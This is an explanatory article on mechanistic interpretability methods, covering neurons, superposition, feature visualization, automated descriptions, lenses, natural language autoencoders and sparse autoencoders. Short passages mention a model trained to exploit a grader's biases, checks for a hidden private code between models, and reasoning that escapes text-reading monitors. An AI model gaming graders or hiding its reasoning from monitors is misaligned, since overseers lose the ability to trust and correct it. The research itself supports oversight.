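# Methods for exploring neural network internals at multiple granularities

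## The parts of a network and the levels at which they can be examined

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple numerical units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes on one number, its activation. Developers design the training process that sets the weights, but in almost all cases they do not know the steps by which the finished network turns input into output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the work as a sequence: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, then test the hypothesis.

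A researcher can examine a single unit, a whole layer, or a group of any size in between. The size of the part examined is called its granularity, and a granularity that suits one purpose often doesn't suit another.

### Image models: positions and channels

A network's input and output layers are easy to interpret. In an image classifier, the input layer holds the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and the output layer holds a probability for each class label. The values in the hidden layers between them have no meanings specified in advance.

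The usual example is GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) built for that year's ImageNet image recognition contest and described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. It assigns each 224 × 224 pixel image to one of 1,000 classes. Like other convolutional networks, it runs the same detectors, called channels, at every position of a grid laid over the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) therefore represents a hidden layer as a three-dimensional block of numbers, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channel. Each number is an activation, and the unit that produces it, one channel at one position, is a neuron.

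In the later half of GoogLeNet, the layer that Olah and colleagues call mixed4d produces 103,488 activations for one picture: 14 × 14 grid positions times 528 channels. The channels come from four sets of detectors placed side by side. Of these, 112 take input from a single grid cell of the layer below, 288 from a patch of 3 × 3 cells, 64 from a patch of 5 × 5, and 64 from a pooled version of the layer's input. The nine layers of this type together produce about 1.24 million activations.

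A researcher can cut the block in several ways.

| Slice of mixed4d | How many there are | Numbers in each | Lost if one number or picture stands for the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 103,488 | 1 | Nothing |
| One position | 196 | 528 | Which detectors were active there |
| One channel | 528 | 196 | Where in the image the detector was active |
| The whole layer | 1 | 103,488 | Both |

Slicing a block of activations keeps all its information, but replacing the numbers in a slice with a single summary loses some. Suppose one channel detects floppy ears, and a researcher adds up its 196 activations to get a single score. An ear on a dog's head and an ear-shaped fold in a blanket can then give the same score, because the sum discards position. Summarizing each position instead loses the distinction between features. A heatmap may show that the area around the dog's head mattered without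 showing whether the ear, the snout or the fur was responsible.

### Transformers: the residual stream and its neurons

Most work on language models concerns transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the architecture through the residual stream, a vector for each token that runs from the first layer to the last. It begins as a stored vector for the token, and each layer adds to it twice. An attention block adds information drawn from the current token and earlier ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward) block adds the result of a computation on the current token alone. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

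The neurons sit inside the MLP block, and each of them works in the same few steps. The block compares the residual stream vector $x$ with the neuron's input weights $w_{\text{in}}$ by taking a dot product, which is large when the two point the same way. A nonlinear function $g$ turns that product into the activation $n$. The block then multiplies the neuron's output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, which training has fixed, by $n$ and adds the result to the residual stream. Summed over all neurons $u$ in the block:

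$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u \, w_{\text{out},u}, \qquad n_u = g(x \cdot w_{\text{in},u})$$

A neuron always adds the same output vector, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. Many recent models use a variant, SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. These produce two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and the activation is their product. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons of this kind. These neurons can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, and a negative activation adds the output vector with its sign reversed.

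Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the token "John" both when the prompt concerns the password cracker John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds the same vector in both cases, although the prompts have little in common.

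Positions and channels have counterparts in a transformer, but the vocabulary differs. A transformer applies the same MLP weights at every token, much as GoogLeNet applies the same detectors at every grid position. A transformer neuron therefore corresponds to a channel in an image model and produces one activation per token. (Writers on image models often say "neuron" when they mean the whole channel.) The counts are also larger. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model whose neurons the *Neuron Persona Library* catalogues individually, has 36 layers with 12,288 MLP neurons each, or 442,368 in all. A 100-token prompt produces about 44 million activations across these neurons.

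Every block adds to the same vector, so a researcher can write the final logits as a sum of contributions, one from each component. But later layers receive only the running total, and *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) cites this mixing as one reason it is hard to trace a later effect back to an individual neuron.

### Directions in activation space

A list of $d$ activations is also a point in a $d$-dimensional space. A direction in that space specifies fixed proportions for combining the activations, and the dot product of the activation vector with the direction measures how much of that combination is present. Each neuron corresponds to the direction along its own axis, but there are infinitely many other directions, and a concept might lie along any of them.

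The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Gender and royalty seem to correspond to directions, which need not coincide with an axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each concept has a direction and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the concepts present, each scaled by the strength of its concept. In this literature, "feature" usually means such a direction together with the concept it stands for.

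A concept may line up with a single neuron because of the network's nonlinear function. If two layers of weights have nothing nonlinear between them, the output is $xW_1W_2$. Rotating the middle vector by a matrix $O$ and undoing the rotation in the next layer gives $xW_1OO^{-1}W_2$, which is the same output. The axes have changed but the network behaves as before, so the original axes had no special meaning. A nonlinear function that acts on each number separately breaks this symmetry and creates what researchers call a privileged basis. MLP neurons have a privileged basis, but word embeddings do not. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask whether a neuron stands for a concept, though Elhage and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee that the neuron does.

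*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on the principal components captured more of what the network did and were easier for people to understand. Sharkey and colleagues find good support for the weak claim that some concepts lie along directions, but they cite models for which the strong claim, that all concepts do, is false.

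### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. The standard example is a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If many units are like this, many labels will have to list several things to be accurate.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore store more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, so when one concept is present, others appear to be slightly present as well.

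Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a very small network. It compresses a list of concept strengths $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and then estimates the original strengths as $\text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $b$ is a learned offset. In one experiment with five concepts and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important concepts when all five were usually present together, but began to store more when each was mostly absent.

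A small example shows why superposition is useful only if concepts that interfere with each other are rarely present together. Suppose five concepts are represented by directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If one concept is present at strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. An offset of −0.31 followed by ReLU sets all four false readings to zero and leaves the true one at 0.69. If two concepts that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the offset and ReLU reduce to zero. The absent concept between them reads 0.62, which becomes 0.31, so the output misses both concepts that are present and includes one that is absent.

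Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from this result. Finding polysemantic neurons in a real network does not establish that it uses superposition, because other arrangements also produce them. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three. The simplest needs only two neurons and two concepts, with one concept along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are enough dimensions for both and the directions are at right angles, so the concepts do not interfere.

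Researchers disagree about how common polysemantic neurons and superposition are. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, take both phenomena as given. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition only in the residual stream. The answer determines whether researchers can study neurons as they are or must first train a tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find better directions.

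### Too many parts to read

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, there would be too many activations to read one by one. Layer mixed4d produces 103,488 activations for a single image, and reading them at five seconds each would take about 144 hours.

Skipping weak activations still leaves many neurons to examine. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open language models by silencing the weakest neurons on each token and measuring how many had to stay to keep the increase in prediction error within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share that had to stay fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons.

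The alternative is to aggregate, which always hides some information. Grouping mixed4d by channel reduces it from 103,488 items to 528 but discards location, and Olah and colleagues found that even hundreds of channels could overwhelm a user. Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that whole layers are too coarse to be natural parts of a network, and that some representations may extend across several layers, so dividing the network between layers would not isolate them. Olah and colleagues describe a trade-off between what a person can take in, which they call human scale, and what the summary preserves. A better grouping eases this trade-off but cannot eliminate it.

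How much loss is tolerable depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose GoogLeNet has labelled a photograph "Labrador retriever". The user may want to know which features, such as floppy ears, the network detected and where in the picture it detected them. Activations show this if someone has worked out what each unit responds to. Or the user may want to know how those detections led to the label. This requires attribution, which estimates how much one part of a network contributed to another part or to the output.

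A neuron can be highly active without affecting the logit of the predicted token. Imagine two neurons in the last MLP block of a transformer, ignoring the rescaling before the logits. The first has an activation of 6, but its output vector is at right angles to the direction that raises the predicted token's logit, so it contributes nothing to that logit. The second has an activation of only 0.5, but each unit of activation raises the logit by 4, so it contributes 2. A display that sorts neurons by activation would still rank the first above the second.

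A person has time to examine only a few of these hundreds of thousands of items, so a summary has to select among them. Olah and colleagues note that it can favour the items that were most active, those that would most change the output if altered, or those that contributed most to the output as it stands. Each criterion gives a different shortlist from the same activations.

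## Giving units a meaning: images, examples and written descriptions

A shortlist identifies units only by index number. Knowing that channel 97 of GoogLeNet's mixed4d layer was strongly active is not useful until someone has worked out what the channel responds to. Researchers explain what units mean using generated images, examples from a dataset or words. Most of these methods describe what activates a unit, but a few describe how the unit affects the output once it is active.

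### Feature visualization

Feature visualization generates an image that makes a chosen unit as active as possible. It does this by changing the image while keeping the weights fixed, the reverse of training.

The procedure begins with an image of random noise, $x_0$, which gives the unit $u$ some activation $a_u(x_0)$. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, then works out for every pixel how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose. The procedure moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times:

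$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\big[a_u(x_t) - \lambda R(x_t)\big]$$

The step size is $\eta$. The term $R$ is a regularizer, a penalty on images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. To visualize a channel instead of a single neuron, researchers usually maximize the channel's average over all positions. For any other direction in activation space, they maximize the activations' dot product with it.

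Without a regularizer, the optimized image is often fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but shows nothing a person can recognize. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reviews the remedies. Some researchers penalize differences between nearby pixels or blur the image as it develops. Others shift or rotate it slightly between steps, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes build up. A widely used method represents the image as a sum of waves and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, which reduces fine detail. A later version, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave at its typical value in photographs and adjusts only how the waves line up.

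All of these remedies make the picture more recognizable, so part of what a viewer recognizes may come from the remedy. The problem is worst when researchers keep the picture natural with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. Görgün and colleagues note that nobody can then tell which parts of the picture reflect the network under study. Olah and colleagues didn't use generative models when they checked GoogLeNet's units, so that whatever appeared in a picture had a causal link to the unit's activation.

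The older methods also work less well on newer and larger networks, where they tend to fill the image with repeated patterns. *VITAL* takes real images that activate the unit strongly, records how the activations in earlier layers are distributed, and adjusts the generated image until its activations have a similar distribution. This goal replaces maximum activation and discourages repetition, because a pattern repeated across the whole image would give some channels too many high activations.

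*VITAL* also weights each earlier activation by its relevance to the chosen unit. Görgün and colleagues illustrate the need for this with an ear-detecting unit in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Earlier channels for the ears and for the background were both highly active, but only the ear channel contributed to the unit. They report that *VITAL* still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements, as do the methods they compared it with.

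A poor visualization can make a meaningful unit look meaningless. Cammarata argues that this happened in the late layers of GoogLeNet, where weak tools made problems with the architecture look worse than they were.

### Top-activating examples

A simpler method is to run the network on a large collection of inputs, record the unit's activation on each, and show the inputs that produced the highest activations. This also works for text, where feature visualization is hard to apply because it relies on making small changes to the input, and a token cannot change slightly into another token. If a neuron can have strongly negative activations, a researcher also needs a list of the inputs that produced the lowest activations.

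Real images can contain things that a unit doesn't respond to. If the top nine images for a channel all show floppy-eared dogs on grass, the channel may respond to the ears, the dogs or the grass. Olah and colleagues chose generated images to avoid such spurious correlations, though they noted that other methods would also work.

The top of the list can also mislead because it covers only the most extreme activations. If a unit responds most strongly to cats and less strongly to cars, its top nine examples may all be cats. Olah and colleagues therefore looked at a range of examples for GoogLeNet's units. They also generated several images for one unit, pushing them to differ from one another, and suggest that displays could use such sets to show a polysemantic unit's different meanings.

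### The semantic dictionary

Olah and colleagues combined activations and feature visualizations in a display they called a semantic dictionary. When a user selects the grid position that covers a Labrador's ear, for example, the display sorts the activations of all 528 channels in mixed4d at that position by strength and shows each channel's feature visualization in place of its index number. Many of these pictures resemble familiar things, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur.

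The pictures don't depend on the photograph, so the software only has to generate them once. Because each channel applies the same detector everywhere, 528 pictures are enough for all 103,488 neurons in the layer. Only the order and the strengths change from one position or photograph to another.

The same approach can generate one image for the combined activation vector at each position, producing a grid of small pictures laid out like the photograph. Each picture can be sized according to the length of its activation vector, to show how strongly the network detected anything at that position. The grids show edges in the early layers and more complex shapes and parts of objects in the later ones.

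It would be simpler to label a channel "floppy ear" and drop the picture. Olah and colleagues argue against this because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different degrees of droopiness, different lengths and different surroundings. One label would make them look like duplicates. Some things are also easy to recognize but have no short name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. And a network may have learned abstractions that people have no concept for at all. (For a network that processes sound, Olah and colleagues suggest using audio clips instead of pictures.)

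A picture can keep detail that a word loses, but viewers may not interpret that detail correctly. Olah and colleagues treated this as an open question. A semantic dictionary works only if a unit means roughly the same thing across different images and its picture conveys that meaning. Olah and colleagues chose GoogLeNet for their demonstrations partly because its units seemed unusually meaningful, so the method may not work as well on other networks.

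### Testing the pictures on people

Researchers have tested pictures of units the way psychologists test perception, by giving people a task with a right answer. Borowski and colleagues introduced the standard task, which Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) describe in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. Participants see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly. They then choose which of two new images also activates the unit strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

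Borowski and colleagues used this task in 2021 to compare feature visualizations of GoogLeNet's units with a simple baseline, natural images. The feature visualizations helped participants, but the natural images helped more. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with the visualizations and 92% with the natural images.

The task is flawed because a participant can succeed by ruling out the wrong answer. If a unit clearly does not respond to corn and one of the two new images shows corn, the participant can pick the other without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues measured this by replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials).

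This affects comparisons between models. In an earlier study with the same task, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. The order reverses when each model is measured from its own baseline, with ViT-B/32 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above its own.

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong option. The features they tested were directions found by sparse autoencoders, not individual neurons. Participants studied a generated image of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where it was active in each photograph. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

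| Model | Training | Location score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

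People could usually tell where a feature would be active. They did best with ViT-B, the older supervised model, and worse with all four of the newer general-purpose models, which are about the same size. Models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas tended to score higher. A model's performance on other tasks didn't predict its scores, though six models are too few to settle that.

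Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest location score and the lowest agreement between descriptions, so how clear a display seems can be misleading. Colin and colleagues showed the generated image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so we can't tell from their results how much each one helped.

### Written descriptions and how to score them

Nobody can write descriptions by hand for the hundreds of thousands of neurons in a language model. In 2023, OpenAI researchers published an automated method that uses one language model as an explainer and another as a simulator.

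The explainer receives passages of text with the neuron's activation marked on each token and proposes a short description, such as "names of password-cracking tools". The simulator receives this description and some new passages, but not the activations. It predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a$ and the real ones $a$:

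$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. The OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more.

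The choice of test passages can greatly change the score. Suppose a neuron's activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 6. The first 6 comes from a passage about password cracking and the second from one about the Bible. A description that mentions only password cracking leads the simulator to predict 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, which gives a score of 0.63. If the test had included only the first three tokens, the same description would have scored a perfect 1.

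Explainers have since become more elaborate, and the interpretability company Goodfire has AI agents write its neuron descriptions. Even a description with a perfect score would cover only what activates the neuron. An explainer given only activations might call the Llama neuron that promotes "John" polysemantic and miss that it always has the same effect on the output.

### Reading the output side

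To see what a neuron does, a researcher can multiply its output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, the final matrix that produces the logits. The neuron promotes tokens with positive values in the result and suppresses those with negative values. When the neuron's activation is negative, these effects reverse.

The logit lens applies the same matrix to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer. Both methods skip the remaining layers, so they assume that a direction has the same meaning in the middle of the network as at the end. In earlier layers this assumption often fails, and the lists become unreadable.

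*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens to correct for this. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case, it records how much each number in the final residual stream would change if each number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ changed slightly. The method averages these tables over 1,000 prompts, over every token position $i$ where the change could occur, and over every position $j$, from $i$ onwards, where it could have an effect. With $r_j$ for the final residual stream at position $j$, the average is:

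$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\,i,\,j\ge i}\;\frac{\partial r_j}{\partial h_{\ell,i}}$$

The result is one matrix per layer, which stands in for all later layers. To read an activation vector $h_\ell$, a researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$, applies the model's usual rescaling and unembedding, and looks at the highest-scoring tokens. The same matrix can help translate a single neuron's output vector into tokens.

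Averaging over many prompts separates a direction's general tendency from its use in one prompt. Suppose a direction represents France. Strengthening it might make "Paris" more likely in a prompt that asks for a capital, and "euro" more likely in one about money. These prompt-specific effects largely average out, while a tendency to make the model mention France remains.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", the model only counted to five. In the middle layers, though, the lens gave "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, these were replaced by the number the model was about to produce. The lens's words seem to reflect something the model uses. When the researchers suppressed the part of the activations that the lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently but struggled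 with more complex reasoning.

The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to the averaging, which gives every token position the same weight even though some positions have very noisy gradients. Their revised version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but they present the work as preliminary. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses, and to produce many false positives.

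Researchers have begun to combine the two kinds of description, which complement each other. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons using their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and Jacobian lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

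### Putting a whole activation into words

A list of single tokens cannot express an idea such as "the user is probably not a native speaker of English". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces whole paragraphs instead. Each paragraph describes the entire residual stream vector at one token, so the method loses detail about individual units.

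A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation vector $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation $z$. The reconstructor reads only $z$ and outputs an estimate of the original vector, $\text{AR}(z)$. Training reduces the average squared error, $\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$. The reconstructor learns by regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a better reconstruction.

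This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. At that stage the reconstructions typically accounted for 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60 and 80%.

The two models could have developed a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

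The researchers also tested whether the explanations describe something that affects the output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers then replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the explanation. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's residual stream. When the intervention was strong enough, the second line usually stopped ending in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

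The method has been most useful for suggesting what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian well before the answer began, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they then found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

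Many details in the explanations are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about details, and that claims which recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text, but there is no such check for claims about the model's own reasoning, such as a plan or a suspicion that it is being tested. The same rules of thumb may not apply to those claims.

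Explanations also vary by layer. In a model trained to exploit the errors of an automated grader, explanations from just before the middle layer mentioned the grader's biases as a known phenomenon, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the general idea.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted its priorities towards tools of this kind. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms, built up from interpretable parts, but this has proved difficult. The team now favours work likely to help with AI safety within 18 months, and translating activations into text is proving more tractable.

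Lindsey also gives practical reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading what it writes may miss more. Investigations of incidents, including cyber exploits against real systems, also often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

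## Learned feature dictionaries, from coarse to fine

Top-activating examples, written descriptions and feature visualizations work for any direction in activation space, not just individual neurons. Researchers first have to find the directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE learns a feature dictionary, which is a list of directions, and approximately rebuilds a layer's activations using only a few of those directions at a time. Researchers choose the length of the list before training, and this largely determines how broad or narrow the features are.

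### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Researchers train it on activations recorded from the model under study, whose own weights don't change. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into one number per feature, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an estimate $\hat x$. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as:

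$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ is that feature's activation. There are usually many more features than there are numbers in $x$. The function $\sigma$ allows no negative activations and sets most of them to zero. Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

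$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, $S$, penalizes the use of many features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without such a limit, a large dictionary could reconstruct every input perfectly from meaningless directions.

The original rule is an L1 penalty, in which $S$ is the sum of the feature activations and $\sigma$ is ReLU. A top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit across a batch, so a complicated token can use more than $k$ features and a simple one fewer.

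Suppose a layer has two activations, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of the input with each direction, which for $x = (2, 2.3)$ gives 2, 2.3 and 3.04. A top-k rule with $k = 1$ keeps only the largest, and the decoder returns 3.04 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.82, 2.43). The squared error is about 0.05.

An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ leads to the same choice. The features (1, 0) and (0, 1) together rebuild $x$ exactly, but their activations add up to 4.3, so the loss is 0.43. The feature (0.6, 0.8) alone has a reconstruction error of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.30, for a loss of 0.35. Lowering its activation from 3.04 to 2.99 reduces the loss slightly, although it makes the reconstruction worse. This shrinkage is a known defect of the L1 penalty and one reason for the newer rules. Halving every activation and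 doubling every direction would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers fix each direction's length at 1.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but a different target. It receives the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - (W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

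An SAE feature describes what is present at one point in the network. A transcoder feature stands in for part of a computation. Its encoder weights specify what it detects before the block and its decoder direction specifies what it adds afterwards, much like the input weights and output vector of a neuron. A researcher can therefore follow an effect through the block by way of a few active features instead of thousands of neurons. Leask and colleagues cite work from 2024 that used transcoders to simplify the analysis of how GPT-2 handles "greater than" comparisons. (Cross-layer transcoders extend the idea by letting one feature contribute to the outputs of several blocks.)

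### Dictionary size and feature splitting

A short dictionary only has room for patterns that come up often, and lengthening it makes room for rarer and more specific ones. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Five of them are shown here.

| Features in the dictionary | Average active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
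| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The largest dictionary is 128 times the size of the smallest and has less than half its error, but uses only about nine more features per token. Most of the improvement comes from having more specific features to choose from.

Some of the new features cover things the smaller dictionary missed. Others come from feature splitting, in which one broad feature becomes several narrow ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of an "animal" feature splitting into features such as "dog" and "cat". Each narrow feature's direction already includes what animals have in common, so the SAE can represent a dog with one active feature, without a separate "animal" feature. In one real case, a feature for base64, a way of writing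 data as ordinary characters, split into features for letters, digits and encoded text.

Splitting is sometimes harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for those that start with a small "l". Both are easy to find, and either the pair or a single combined feature could be more useful, depending on the task. Splitting is a more serious problem if the model itself relies on the broad concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) points out that a dictionary with features for commas, periods and question marks may have none for punctuation in general, even if the model's later layers respond to that broader concept.

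### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature remains. An "animal" feature may be active on cats, horses and sheep but not on dogs, because a separate "dog" feature is active on them instead. The top-activating examples for the "animal" feature would all show animals, so they would not reveal that dogs are missing.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Let (1, 0) be the direction for "animal" and (0, 1) the direction for whatever sets dogs apart from other animals, so that the activation vector on a dog token is (1, 1). The SAE can reconstruct this vector exactly with two features, each at strength 1, or with a single "dog" feature that points along (0.71, 0.71), at strength 1.41, leaving "animal" at zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the L1 penalty is 0.20 for two features and 0.14 for one, so training moves towards the single feature.

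This saving depends on every dog being an animal. If the dog concept also occurred without the animal concept, the combined feature would add an animal component where there was none. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four artificial concepts in a 50-dimensional space. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one concept occurred only alongside another, the broader concept's feature stopped activating whenever the narrower concept was present, and the narrower concept's feature pointed along the sum of the two concepts' directions.

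Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's model Gemma-2-2B. One feature in a layer 3 dictionary seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting it to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect was no longer significant when they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction before intervening.

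To measure how often this happens, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled examples, to detect each first letter from the activations. They then collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main features were active. One of these tokens counts as a case of absorption if a feature outside the main ones is aligned with the probe and affects the model's answer much more than any other feature does. The absorption rate is the number of absorption cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly.

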